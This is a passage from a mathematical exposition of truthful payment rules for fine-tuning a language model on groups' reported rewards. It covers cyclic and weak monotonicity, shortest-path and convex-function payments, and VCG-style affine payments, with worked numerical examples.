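DSIC holds exactly when this inequality holds for every ordered pair of reports. Each l is an upper bound on how much more one report may cost than another. Swapping the two reports gives a lower bound as well, because p(t) − p(t′) must be at least −l(t, t′). The developer must find one price per report so that every difference stays within its bounds.

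### Why every cycle must add up to at least zero

Suppose such prices exist. Pick any finite list of reports t₀, t₁, …, tₖ, write down the inequality for each step from one report to the next, and add a last step from tₖ back to t₀. In the sum of these inequalities, every price appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the payments cancel. What remains is

l(t₀, t₁) + l(t₁, t₂) + … + l(tₖ, t₀) ≥ 0

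Cyclic monotonicity requires this to hold for every group and every finite cycle of reports, whatever the others report and whatever the initial model. (Sun and colleagues call it cycle monotonicity.) Any implementable rule must satisfy it. The perverse rule with a single group violates it. That rule produced B for a group that wanted A and A for a group that wanted B, so either type loses 1 by being honest, and the cycle of two reports adds up to −2.

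Suppose each report in the cycle comes from a separate customer whose true preferences are the ones in the report. Each customer starts with the model meant for it, then takes over the previous customer's model. The sum above is the total value they lose by this exchange, so if it is negative, they gain value in total. If they exchange bills along with models, the total of the bills stays the same, so at least one customer is better off with the previous customer's model and bill than with its own. That customer has a reason to lie, and whatever the prices, there will be at least one such customer. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, similarly interprets the honesty constraints as a ban on envy between customers.

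### Payments as shortest paths

The other half of the theorem is that if no cycle has a negative sum, some set of prices satisfies all the inequalities at once. This is less obvious, but one can prove it by constructing the prices.

We can represent every possible report as a node in a graph, with an arrow from each report t′ to each other report t. The arrow has length l(t′, t), which may be negative. Cyclic monotonicity means that no cycle in this graph has negative length. We then choose any report t* as a starting point and let p(t) be the length of the shortest path from t* to t.

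One way to reach t is to follow the shortest path to t′ and then take the arrow from t′ to t. The shortest path to t can't be longer than this particular one, so

p(t) ≤ p(t′) + l(t′, t)

This is the honesty inequality for t and t′. The same argument works for any two reports, so the payments make honesty a best choice for every type.

The argument needs shortest paths to exist, so no cycle can have negative length. If one did, a path could repeat it and its length would fall without limit. If none does, visiting a node twice never shortens a path. With infinitely many reports there may be no shortest path, only paths whose lengths approach a limit, and the developer then charges that limit. The limit is finite because adding the arrow from t back to t* turns any path from t* to t into a cycle, whose length can't be negative. The path's length is therefore at least −l(t, t*), and l is bounded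 because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and group sizes have an upper limit. Rochet's theorem thus covers infinite domains such as the set of all reward vectors.

The proof assumes very little about language models. Utility must be quasi-linear, since otherwise the payments would not cancel, but the outcomes can be anything and the values needn't follow any formula. A weaker form of the result also holds for auctions in which one bidder's value depends on what other bidders know. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) gives the same test on cycles and also builds payments from shortest paths, but honesty is a best choice only if the other bidders are honest too. Fine-tuning would resemble these auctions if one hospital's feedback contained information about which answers are good for another hospital's patients. Sun and colleagues rule that out by assuming that each group's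 value depends only on its own rewards.

### The running example with three possible reports

Suppose the developer knows that group 1 has one member and that its rewards are either (1, 1), (1, 0.4) or (1, 0). Group 2 again reports (0, 1), the penalty is KL with λ = 1, and the initial model is evenly split. The trained model then produces A with probability 0.269 if group 1 reports (1, 1), 0.401 if it reports (1, 0.4), and 0.5 if it reports (1, 0).

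A group with rewards (1, 0.4) gains 0.6 for every unit of probability that moves from B to A. By reporting truthfully instead of claiming (1, 1), it gains 0.6 × (0.401 − 0.269) = 0.079. The other values of l follow in the same way:

| True rewards | Gain from honesty over reporting (1, 1) | Over reporting (1, 0.4) | Over reporting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | – | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.079 | – | −0.059 |
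| (1, 0) | 0.231 | 0.099 | – |

Three reports form five cycles. The three cycles between pairs of reports add up to 0.079, 0.231 and 0.039, and the two cycles through all three reports, one in each direction, add up to 0.178 and 0.172. None of these sums is negative, so a payment rule exists.

One set of payments comes from the lengths of the shortest paths from (1, 1), where the payment is 0. The shortest path to (1, 0.4) is the direct arrow, with length 0.079. The shortest path to (1, 0) goes through (1, 0.4) and has length 0.079 + 0.099 = 0.178, compared with 0.231 for the direct arrow. The payments for the three reports are therefore 0, 0.079 and 0.178.

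A group with rewards (1, 0.4) now gets a utility of about 0.56 if it reports them honestly and 0.52 if it exaggerates by reporting (1, 0). A group whose rewards really are (1, 0) gets 0.32 if it reports them honestly and exactly the same if it understates its preference by reporting (1, 0.4), so it gains nothing by lying.

These are the highest payments the developer can charge if the report (1, 1) is free. The honesty inequalities add up along a path, so a report's price can exceed the starting report's price by at most the length of the shortest path from the starting report to it. Starting from a different report gives different payments. The table shows the payments for all three starting reports, with each row shifted by a constant so that (1, 1) is free. The shift does not affect incentives.

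| Starting report | Price of (1, 1) | Price of (1, 0.4) | Price of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.079 | 0.178 |
| (1, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0.099 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.059 |

Other payments work too. If reporting (1, 1) is free, the price of reporting (1, 0.4) can be anything from 0 to 0.079. Reporting (1, 0) must then cost between 0.059 and 0.099 more than reporting (1, 0.4). With a smaller surcharge, a group with rewards (1, 0.4) would exaggerate by reporting (1, 0), and with a larger one, a group with rewards (1, 0) would understate by reporting (1, 0.4).

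Frongillo and Kash prove in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) that the developer can always set prices one at a time like this. Once some reports have consistent prices, the price of the next report can lie anywhere in an interval. The shortest paths to and from the reports already priced determine the ends of that interval. Each extra report in the domain can narrow the intervals. If group 1 might also have rewards (1, 0.7), the price of (1, 0.4) has to lie between 0.021 and 0.061. Whether payments are unique depends on how much freedom remains in the full domain.

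All these numbers depend on group 2's report. If group 2 were indifferent and reported (1, 1), the shortest-path payments from (1, 1) would be 0, 0.087 and 0.173. The developer needs a separate diagram for each group and each combination of the other groups' reports, and the rule is implementable only if no diagram contains a negative cycle.

### Honest utility as a convex function

Because a group's value is linear in the model's probabilities, Rochet's condition also has a geometric form. Multiplying a group's reward vector r by its size w gives a single vector θ = wr. Both w and r can be recovered from θ, since w is the largest entry of θ under maximum normalisation and the sum of its entries under summation normalisation. For example, a group of one with rewards (1, 0.4) has θ = (1, 0.4), and a group of three with the same rewards has θ = (3, 1.2).

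Let π_θ be the model that results from the report θ. A group whose true vector is θ and which reports θ′ has utility

Σₓ π_θ′(x) θ(x) − p(θ′)

For a fixed report θ′, a group's utility changes with its true θ along a straight line, or a flat plane if there are several responses. The slope in the direction of response x is the probability π_θ′(x). Each possible report gives one such plane, and a group that chooses its report freely gets the height of the highest plane at its true θ, written G(θ). Because G is the upper surface of a collection of planes, it is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph.

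If honesty is always a best choice, G(θ) is the group's honest utility. The plane for the report θ then touches the surface at θ and doesn't rise above it anywhere else:

G(θ′) ≥ G(θ) + Σₓ π_θ(x) (θ′(x) − θ(x))

Mathematicians call a vector of slopes with this property a subgradient of G at θ. Where G is smooth, the only subgradient is the ordinary gradient, but at a kink there are several.

The argument also runs backwards. Suppose someone finds a convex function G for which π_θ is a subgradient at every θ. The developer can then charge

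p(θ) = Σₓ π_θ(x) θ(x) − G(θ)

A group that reports its true θ gets G(θ). If it reports θ′ instead, it gets G(θ′) + Σₓ π_θ′(x) (θ(x) − θ′(x)), which is at most G(θ) by the subgradient inequality at θ′. So a training rule is implementable exactly when, for each group and each set of reports from the others, the model is a subgradient of some convex function of θ. If the size w is public and the group reports only r, then wπ must be a subgradient of some convex function of r, because the slope with respect to r is wπ.

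Mathematicians knew much of this before economists needed it. Rockafellar (1966), in *Characterization of the Subdifferentials of Convex Functions*, had already used cyclic monotonicity to describe which mappings are subgradients of convex functions. His condition looks different at first:

Σⱼ Σₓ π_θⱼ(x) (θⱼ₊₁(x) − θⱼ(x)) ≤ 0

for every cycle θ₀, θ₁, … that returns to its start. But l(θⱼ, θⱼ₊₁) is the value of θⱼ₊₁'s own model minus the value of θⱼ's model, both calculated with the rewards θⱼ₊₁. Adding these round the cycle and regrouping the terms by model gives the same sum with the opposite sign. Rochet recalls that Rockafellar was visiting Paris while he was working on his note, and encouraged him to extend the result to utilities of any form.

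Frongillo and Kash connect the two proofs by interpreting a shortest path as the minimum amount by which honest utility must rise from one report to another. Adding up these minimum rises from a fixed starting point produces a convex function with the right slopes. Shortest-path payments therefore give each type the lowest utility compatible with honesty, given the price at the starting report.

Frongillo and Kash's version of the theorem is also useful here because it doesn't require a convex domain. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy the maximum convention, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) doesn't, and whole-number group sizes leave further gaps in the domain. Frongillo and Kash show that a convex function must still exist over the whole region, including the gaps, though only its slopes at possible reports matter.

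The convex form also doesn't require a group to care only about average reward. A group that valued variety could list its value for every possible model instead of its reward for every response. Its utility would be linear in that list, so the theorem would still apply. But the list would be infinitely long, which would make the convex function much harder to handle.

### The convex function for the KL penalty

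For an SW-Max rule with the KL penalty, one can write the function down. Let R₋ᵢ(x) be the total reward that the other groups report for response x. Then

G(θ) = λ log Σₓ π₀(x) exp((θ(x) + R₋ᵢ(x))/λ) + C

where C is a constant that group i's report can't change. Differentiating with respect to θ(x) gives π₀(x) exp((θ(x) + R₋ᵢ(x))/λ) divided by the sum of such terms over all responses. This is the probability that the trained model gives to x. The function is convex, so payments exist for every reward vector and every group size at once.

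In the running example, choose C so that the report (1, 1) is free. The formula then gives group 1 these amounts:

| Report, if true | Value of the model | Honest utility G | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, (1, 1) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| One member, (1, 0.4) | 0.641 | 0.600 | 0.041 |
| One member, (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.120 |
| Three members, (1, 0.4) each | 2.442 | 2.058 | 0.384 |

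The payments for the first three reports are within the intervals found earlier. The last row covers the more profitable lie, inflating the head count. If a one-member group with rewards (1, 0.4) claims three members, the model's value to it rises from 0.641 to 0.814, but its payment rises from 0.041 to 0.384, so its utility falls from 0.600 to 0.430.

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) uses a function of this kind in an auction where advertisers pay to influence a language model's replies. The auction generates a list of candidate replies instead of training a model. Advertisers report their rewards, and the auction draws one candidate at random, with odds that grow exponentially with its total reward. For any given list, these odds are the slopes of a convex function like G, with a sum over the candidates in place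 of the sum over all responses. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy even if the list is too short to reproduce the ideal model. Rochet's theorem applies to the rule the developer runs, whether or not that rule maximises anything over the full set of responses.

For other smooth rules, one can test for a convex function without guessing its formula. Rochet notes that cyclic monotonicity of a smooth rule is equivalent to two conditions on its derivatives, provided the domain is regular enough. The first is symmetry, which means that a small increase in the reported reward for x must change the probability of y by as much as the same increase for y would change the probability of x. Under the KL penalty, both changes are −π(x)π(y)/λ per unit of reward. The second is that a small change in the report must never move the model against the direction of the change. If δ(x) is the change in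 the reported reward for x, the sum over all x of δ(x) times the resulting change in π(x) must be at least zero. Under the KL penalty, this sum is approximately the variance of δ under the trained model divided by λ, which can't be negative.

### Why the condition is hard to check directly

Sun and colleagues say in an appendix that checking cyclic monotonicity for a general training rule is "a complex task", and they leave the search for a simpler condition to future work. The number of cycles looks like the main obstacle. Three reports form five cycles, ten form more than a million, and a continuous domain has infinitely many.

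For a finite list of n reports, however, standard shortest-path algorithms can detect a negative cycle in roughly n³ steps, without checking every cycle separately. The developer has to train only n models, one for each report, and can then compute every l as a difference between two average rewards.

The main difficulty is the number of possible reports. Real language models have vastly more than ten possible responses, but suppose there are only ten and a group states its reward for each to one decimal place. Under maximum normalisation, the group can choose among 11¹⁰ − 10¹⁰ reports, or about 16 billion. Each report requires its own fine-tuned model, and the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning for different group sizes and for every combination of reports from the other groups.

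Finding one negative cycle in a sample of reports proves that a rule is not implementable. Finding none doesn't prove that the rule is implementable on a continuous domain, because a negative cycle may run through reports outside the sample. Average rewards are also estimated, so a sum slightly below zero may be due to sampling error.

Checking a particular payment rule is easier than finding out whether one exists. Frongillo and Kash, generalising a result by Carroll (2012), show that if the domain is convex, you can check a rule by comparing each type only with the types in some small neighbourhood around it. If no type gains by a small lie, none gains by a large one, because the inequalities for small steps along the straight line between two reports combine into the inequality for the whole distance. Reward vectors under summation normalisation form a convex domain if group sizes are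 public. Under maximum normalisation they don't, so using this shortcut there would require further argument.

Proving that a rule is implementable therefore usually requires either a formula for the convex function or some special structure in the rule or the domain. Much of the literature that Rochet surveys looks for such structure, especially cases where checking cycles of two reports is enough.

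## Is it enough to compare reports two at a time?

Cyclic monotonicity covers cycles of every length. The shortest ones contain only two reports, t and t′. Weak monotonicity is the condition that none of these adds up to less than zero:

l(t′, t) + l(t, t′) ≥ 0

In other words, if two groups with different preferences swapped the models meant for them, their total value would never rise. Every implementable rule satisfies this condition, because it is part of cyclic monotonicity. In terms of the size-weighted reward vectors θ and θ′, it becomes

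Σₓ (π_θ(x) − π_θ′(x)) (θ(x) − θ′(x)) ≥ 0

So when a group changes its report, the model has to move, on balance, in the direction of the change. The probability of one response may still fall when its reported reward rises, as long as the other changes make up for it.

Weak monotonicity would be a much more convenient test than Rochet's if it were sufficient. Whether it is sufficient depends on the shape of the domain and on how many different models the rule can produce.

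### Preferences on a single scale

With only two responses, A and B, one number describes everything that matters about a group. If the model produces A with probability q, the group's value is w r(B) + s q, where s = w(r(A) − r(B)) measures how strongly the group prefers A. The first term is the same for every model. Weak monotonicity then reduces to

(s − s′)(q(s) − q(s′)) ≥ 0

which means that the probability of A must never fall as the reported intensity s rises. Any rule with this property is implementable.

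Longer cycles add no further condition here. If three reports have intensities s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ s₃ and lead to probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ of A, the direct arrow from the first report to the third has length s₃(q₃ − q₁). The path through the second report has length s₂(q₂ − q₁) + s₃(q₃ − q₂), which is smaller by (s₃ − s₂)(q₂ − q₁). Neither factor is negative, so going through the second report never makes the path longer. The same is true of arrows pointing down the scale. We can therefore replace every arrow in a cycle with steps between neighbouring reports without increasing the total length. A cycle returns to its start, so it crosses each gap between neighbours as often upwards as downwards. Each upward step can then be paired with a downward step to form a cycle of two reports, whose length is never negative by weak monotonicity.

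Myerson (1981) gave the matching payments in his work on auctions. In the notation used here,

p(s) = p(0) + s q(s) − ∫₀ˢ q(z) dz

The developer can choose p(0), the price of reporting indifference. This choice determines the other prices, because a group's utility from reporting honestly, excluding the fixed term w r(B), must grow at the rate q(s) as s rises.

In the running example, where group 2 reports (0, 1), the probability of A is q(s) = 1/(1 + e¹⁻ˢ). A one-member group with rewards (1, 0.4) has s = 0.6 and q = 0.401. The product s q(s) is 0.241 and the integral of q from 0 to 0.6 is 0.200, so the group pays 0.041 if an indifferent group pays nothing. For the report (1, 0), the payment is 0.500 − 0.380 = 0.120. Both payments match those derived from the convex function for the KL penalty.

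The formula also works for rules that don't maximise anything. Suppose the developer trains the model to produce A if group 1 reports an intensity of at least 0.7, and B otherwise. The group pays nothing if it reports less than 0.7. Otherwise it pays s − (s − 0.7) = 0.7, however strong the preference it reports. The winner of a second-price auction similarly pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

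### Finitely many outcomes

With three or more responses, a single number no longer captures a group's preferences, and the argument about steps along a line breaks down. Economists found that weak monotonicity can still be sufficient if the rule has only finitely many outcomes. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved this for deterministic rules on many convex domains in *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation* (2006). Their main example is the domain in which a person may attach any non-negative value to each alternative. (A domain is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.)

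Saks and Yu (2005) extended the result to every convex domain. Müller, Perea and Wolf set out the assumptions in *Weak Monotonicity and Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*. Utility is quasi-linear, the rule selects one of m possible outcomes, and a person's type is a list of m values, one for each outcome. The set of possible lists must be convex. Under these conditions, a rule is implementable exactly when it is weakly monotone.

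The theorem would apply directly to a language model that always gave the same response to a prompt. But the outcome of a training rule is a probability distribution over responses, and there are infinitely many possible distributions. Under the KL penalty, any real change in a group's preferences produces a different one. Archer and Kleinberg (2008), in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, note that weak monotonicity is not sufficient with infinitely many outcomes, even if preferences vary in only two dimensions.

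*Monotonicity and Implementability* (Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, 2010) shows that weak monotonicity also suffices for rules that choose among lotteries, if the domain is convex and the rule uses only finitely many lotteries. Randomness alone is therefore not the obstacle. The proof, in the *Supplementary Material for Monotonicity and Implementability*, cuts the domain into convex pieces on which the rule uses fewer lotteries, and shows that payments for the pieces fit together along the cuts.

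A developer could take advantage of this by training a set of models in advance and using the groups' reports only to choose among them. Sun and colleagues similarly simplify the problem in their experiments by replacing the space of all possible models with a finite set of hybrids.

If the menu is finite and each model has a fixed price, a group prefers one model to another exactly when the difference in value exceeds the difference in price. A flat boundary, perpendicular to the difference between the two models' probability vectors, therefore separates the reports that lead to one model from those that lead to the other. Frongillo and Kash use this geometry to give a new proof of Saks and Yu's theorem. They show that if a rule is weakly monotone on a convex domain, some set of prices would produce its boundaries.

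### Three responses in a circle

Suppose there are three responses, arranged in a circle so that 2 follows 1, 3 follows 2 and 1 follows 3. A group with one member wants only one of them, and the developer knows its size. The rule gives the group its favourite with probability 0.4, the next response with probability 0.5 and the remaining one with probability 0.1:

| The group wants only | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 |
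|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Response 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Response 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose one group wants response 1 and another wants response 2. Each gets 0.4 from its own model, for a total of 0.8. If they swapped models, the first would get 0.1 and the second 0.5, for a total of 0.6. The two-report cycle adds up to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The pattern is circular, so the other pairs give the same result, and the rule is weakly monotone.

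Now suppose each group takes the model meant for the group whose favourite comes just before its own in the circle. Each then gets its favourite with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, so each loses 0.1 by being honest, and the cycle of three adds up to −0.3. No payments can make this rule truthful. To stop a group that wants response 2 from reporting that it wants response 1, the developer must charge at least 0.1 less for reporting 2 than for reporting 1. For the same reason, reporting 3 must cost at least 0.1 less than reporting 2, and reporting 1 at least 0.1 less than reporting 3. Together, these conditions require the price of reporting 1 to be at least 0.3 lower than itself, which is impossible.

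This rule uses only three models, but it doesn't contradict Saks and Yu, because a domain of three separate reward vectors isn't convex. A convex domain that contains all three must also contain (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the report of an indifferent group. Suppose the rule gives this group the model meant for a group that wants response 1. If the indifferent group swapped models with a group that wants response 2, it would lose nothing and the other group would gain 0.1, which violates weak monotonicity. Giving the indifferent group either of the other two models leads to the same kind of violation. So if the developer keeps to these three models, comparing reports two at a time reveals the problem once the domain includes an indifferent group.

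### Which domains make pairwise checks sufficient

Ashlagi and colleagues identify exactly which domains guarantee that every weakly monotone rule with finitely many lotteries is implementable. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change which lottery it prefers, so they first subtract each reward vector's average from its entries. The resulting set of vectors must either vary in at most one dimension or have a convex closure, where the closure is the set together with its limit points. Otherwise, they can construct a weakly monotone rule that no payments implement.

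In two dimensions, the construction places a small triangle inside a gap in the domain. Extending each side of the triangle past one corner divides the rest of the plane into three regions, and the rule assigns one lottery to each region. Every pair of reports passes the pairwise test, but three reports on different boundaries form a negative cycle. In higher dimensions, a prism replaces the triangle, and the negative cycle has four reports.

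Their result applies under both ways of normalising rewards. Maximum normalisation leaves gaps in the domain, such as (0.5, 0.5), but the permitted report (1, 1) expresses the same preferences. More generally, once constants are ignored, maximum normalisation allows a one-member group to have any preferences in which the best and worst responses differ by at most 1, and these preferences form a convex set. The result also holds when group sizes are private, because a group of the largest permitted size can express any preference that a smaller group can by reporting milder rewards. The same is true under summation normalisation. A developer who chooses from a fixed, finite set of models therefore needs only weak monotonicity under either convention.

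### A convex domain with infinitely many models

The circular rule is a more serious counterexample if the developer extends it to every non-negative reward vector that sums to 1. The simplest extension mixes the three models in proportion to the rewards. For example, a group with rewards (0.5, 0.5, 0) gets an equal mixture of the first two models, and an indifferent group gets each response with probability 1/3. The domain is now a filled triangle, which is convex, but the rule produces infinitely many models.

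Let δ(x) be the difference between two reports in the reward for response x. The two-report cycle adds up to

0.4 (δ(1)² + δ(2)² + δ(3)²) + 0.6 (δ(1)δ(2) + δ(2)δ(3) + δ(3)δ(1))

Because both reports add up to 1, the differences between them add up to zero, so the sum of the three pairwise products of these differences is minus half the sum of their squares. The expression simplifies to 0.1 times the sum of the squares, which is positive whenever the reports differ. So the extended rule passes every pairwise check on a convex domain, but the domain's three corners still form a cycle that sums to −0.3.

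Checking cycles of three as well is still not enough. If the probabilities change from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the rule is extended in the same way, every pair of reports still passes, and so does every cycle of three. But a cycle of nine reports, evenly spaced along the edges of the triangle, adds up to −0.05. The smaller the tilt towards the next response, the longer the cycle needed to detect it, and only a rule with no tilt is implementable. If the group's favourite gets 0.4 and the other two responses get 0.3 each, the developer can make the extended rule truthful by charging 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards.

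### Why circulation rules out payments

The model's probabilities are the slopes of a group's honest utility, so we can find the difference in utility between any two reports by moving from one to the other in small steps and adding up the changes. Under the tilted rules, the total would depend on the path we take between the reports, so payments can't make these rules truthful.

In the original circular rule, moving straight from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) shifts reward from response 1 to response 2. Utility changes along the way at a rate equal to the probability of response 2 minus the probability of response 1. This rate rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3, so utility rises by 0.2 in all. Going through (0, 0, 1) instead follows two edges against the direction of the circle, and utility falls by 0.2 on each, or 0.4 in all. The same group would have to be both 0.2 better off and 0.4 worse off at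 (0, 1, 0) than at (1, 0, 0). The total change in utility once around the triangle, called the circulation, is 0.6 when it should be zero.

Müller and colleagues prove that the absence of circulation is all that weak monotonicity lacks. If the domain is convex and valuations are linear in the type, a rule is implementable exactly when it is weakly monotone and path independent, meaning that every route between two reports gives the same total. They require only that honesty be best on average when the others are honest, but the argument also works for DSIC if we hold the others' reports fixed. Starting from any report θ* with a chosen price, the payment is

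p(θ) = p(θ*) + Σₓ π_θ(x) θ(x) − Σₓ π_θ*(x) θ*(x) − ∫ π · dθ

where the integral runs from θ* to θ along any path in the domain. With two responses, this reduces to Myerson's formula.

Neither weak monotonicity nor the absence of circulation implies the other. The extended circular rule is weakly monotone but has circulation. Another rule gives a group its favourite response with probability 0.2 and each of the other two with probability 0.4, again mixing the models for groups with mixed preferences. It has no circulation, but it is not weakly monotone, because two groups with different favourites would gain 0.4 in total by swapping models.

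### The symmetry test for smooth rules

If the model changes smoothly with the report, a developer can look for circulation in the derivatives. Consider a tiny square loop. Raise the reward for response x by h, then raise the reward for y by h, then lower x's reward again, and finally lower y's. Utility rises by h times π(x) in the first step and falls by h times π(x) in the third, but y's reward is higher by then, so π(x) may have changed. The same applies to π(y) in the second and fourth steps. The circulation around the loop is therefore approximately

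h² (∂π(y)/∂r(x) − ∂π(x)/∂r(y))

For the circulation around every tiny loop to vanish, the matrix of derivatives of π with respect to rᵢ must be symmetric, which is the condition Rochet noted. A convex domain has no holes, so we can fill any large loop with tiny ones, and symmetry everywhere removes all circulation.

Rochet's other condition is that a small change in the report never moves the model against that change. This is weak monotonicity for nearby reports, and it requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. A smooth rule on a convex domain is implementable if and only if it meets both conditions. Archer and Kleinberg explain this result and credit its substance to McAfee and McMillan (1988).

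Under either convention for normalising rewards, a group can't always change one reward while leaving the others alone. Since constants don't matter, the developer can measure rewards relative to one response instead. For the extended circular rule, with rewards measured relative to response 3, the derivatives are:

| | Per unit of reward for 1 | Per unit of reward for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability of 1 | 0.067 | −0.233 |
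| Change in the probability of 2 | 0.167 | 0.067 |

The two cross-effects, −0.233 and 0.167, should be equal, and they don't even have the same sign. Without the tilt, both would be −0.033.

Nobody can compute the whole matrix for a real language model, since it has a row and a column for nearly every possible response. But symmetry also has to hold for broad changes in the rewards. A developer with one scoring function for brevity and another for formality could train three models: one on a group's reported rewards, one with a small multiple of the brevity score added to those rewards, and one with the same multiple of the formality score added instead. If the rule is implementable, rewarding brevity raises average formality by about as much as rewarding formality raises average brevity. A clear mismatch would prove that no payments can make the rule truthful, if the added rewards are small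 and the averages are accurate. A match is much weaker evidence, because circulation could still appear for other changes or near other reports.

### Rules with jumps

Many training rules don't respond smoothly to reports. A rule that chooses the best model for the worst-off group, for instance, can change its choice abruptly when a different group becomes the worst off. Archer and Kleinberg replace the derivatives with two conditions that don't require smoothness. The first is weak monotonicity between each report and the reports near it. The second, which they call vortex-freeness, is that for every report and every plane through it, the circulation is zero around all sufficiently small triangles in that plane with a corner at the report. On a convex domain, a rule is implementable if and only if it meets both conditions.

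Their proof compares the sum around a cycle of reports with the circulation around the polygon that joins them. Weak monotonicity ensures that the sum is at least as large as the circulation. Cutting the polygon into triangles, and those into smaller ones, shows that the circulation is zero. The sum therefore can't be negative, so by Rochet's theorem there are payments that make the rule truthful.

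It follows that if a rule is implementable in some neighbourhood of every report, it is implementable on the whole domain. This is a strong result because the payments could be different in each neighbourhood. The local test in Carroll's *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?* (2012) applies to a payment rule that already exists, but Archer and Kleinberg's result doesn't require one. Their result can fail if the domain isn't convex, even if it is two-dimensional and has no holes.

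It also follows that two dimensions are the hardest case. Weak monotonicity is equivalent to implementability along every straight line in the domain. Archer and Kleinberg show that checking every flat two-dimensional slice instead is enough, however many responses there are. *Characterizing Implementable Allocation Rules in Multi-dimensional Environments* proves the same without assuming that value is linear in the type. With finitely many outcomes and continuous valuations, checking straight lines is enough.

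Without linearity, though, implementability along a line may require more than comparing pairs of reports. *Convex Choice* (2024) gives a condition under which weak monotonicity is again sufficient for rules with finitely many outcomes. The condition is that, as a person's type moves along a straight line, the difference in value between any two outcomes never switches between rising and falling. This would hold if groups reported an ideal combination of traits, such as length and formality, and disliked a model in proportion to its squared distance from that ideal.

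Archer and Kleinberg's "truthful stitching" applies to rules with separate branches. Suppose a developer divides a convex domain into pieces and uses a different implementable rule on each, such as a weak KL penalty for groups with strong preferences and a stronger penalty for everyone else. If the pieces have reasonably regular boundaries and each rule is continuous up to the edge of its piece, the developer only has to check weak monotonicity across the boundaries. This condition is still demanding, because with three or more responses the model's jump at a boundary must be at right angles to the boundary, just as it is for a finite menu. Otherwise two groups on opposite sides could gain by swapping models. An arbitrarily placed threshold will therefore usually make the combined rule impossible to implement.

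## How do payments make a welfare-maximising rule truthful?

One formula gives payments that make any SW-Max rule truthful, whatever the penalty and however many responses there are, so there is no need to search for negative cycles. Each group pays the amount by which its presence lowers the rest of the developer's objective.

### Charging for harm to others

The simplest case is an auction of a single item. In 1961 Vickrey proposed giving the item to the highest bidder and charging the second-highest bid. A bid then decides only whether the bidder wins. A bidder wants to win exactly when its value exceeds the highest rival bid, so it can't do better than to bid its true value. Nisan considers and rejects two obvious alternatives. Giving the winner the item free would let every bidder gain by exaggerating. An honest winner would make no profit if it had to pay its own bid, so bidders would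 offer less than the item is worth to them.

Charging each group its own reported value does not make a training rule truthful either. In the running example, group 1 has rewards (1, 0.4) and group 2 has (0, 1). If group 1 reported honestly, it would pay 0.641, which is all that the model is worth to it. If it reported (1, 0), it would get a model worth 0.700 to it and pay only 0.500.

The second-highest bid is also the value the next bidder would have got from the item if the winner had stayed away. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to any collective choice. It picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant the total value the others lose because that participant is present.

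Shah's lecture slides, *CSC304 L8*, build this charge in two steps. First, the organiser pays each participant the total value that the others report for the chosen outcome. Each participant's utility then equals the total value to everyone, so each participant wants the organiser to maximise that total, and an honest report lets the organiser do so. These payments are expensive. To give away one Xbox, Shah would have to pay every friend who doesn't get it the full value of the console to the friend who does. The second step therefore charges each participant an amount that their own report can't change, which leaves their incentives the same. Clarke sets this amount to the highest total value that the others could have had without the participant.

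### Why the bill must include the penalty

An SW-Max rule subtracts a penalty from total value, so it doesn't generally choose the model with the highest total value. Sun and colleagues point out that the textbook VCG payment therefore doesn't apply directly.

Suppose the developer charged group 1 only for the harm it causes group 2. Without group 1, training would produce B with probability 0.731, and group 2 would value the model at 0.731. If group 1 joined and reported honestly, group 2's value would fall to 0.599. Group 1 would pay the difference, 0.132, and be left with a net value of about 0.51.

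But group 1 could do better by claiming to want only B, the response it likes less. The model would then produce B with probability 0.881. This model is worth only about 0.47 to group 1, but group 2 would be about 0.15 better off than if group 1 were absent, and the developer would pay group 1 that amount. Group 1 would end up with about 0.62 in total.

These charges make group 1 care about total value, which is 1 for A and 1.4 for B. Total value is highest when the model always produces B. The penalty stops the developer well short of that, so group 1 lies to push the model further toward B.

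Sun and colleagues solve the problem by counting the penalty as part of what a group's presence can affect. They define the objective without group i as

W₋ᵢ(π) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ v(π; rⱼ) − D(π‖π₀)

This leaves out group i's valuation but keeps the whole penalty. Let π be the model trained on all the reports, and let π₋ᵢ be the model that maximises W₋ᵢ, which is what the rule would choose if group i were absent. The affine payment is

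pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(π)

The name comes from affine maximisers, rules that maximise a weighted sum of valuations plus a fixed term for each outcome. In an SW-Max rule, every group's valuation has weight 1, and the fixed term for model π is −D(π‖π₀).

*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) interprets a closely related rule by adding an imaginary player who cares only about entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the outcomes. For an SW-Max rule, the imaginary player would care only about keeping the model close to π₀, valuing model π at −D(π‖π₀). The rule then maximises the total value to the groups and this player, and the affine payment is the ordinary VCG payment in the game that includes this player. The developer already knows the imaginary player's preferences, so it needs no honest report from that player.

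In the running example, group 1's presence makes group 2 worse off by 0.132. But it also moves the model back towards the initial even split, which reduces the penalty by 0.091. Group 1 pays the difference, 0.041.

### Why honesty is the best choice

Whatever group i reports, the developer trains some model π and charges the affine payment. The group's utility is then

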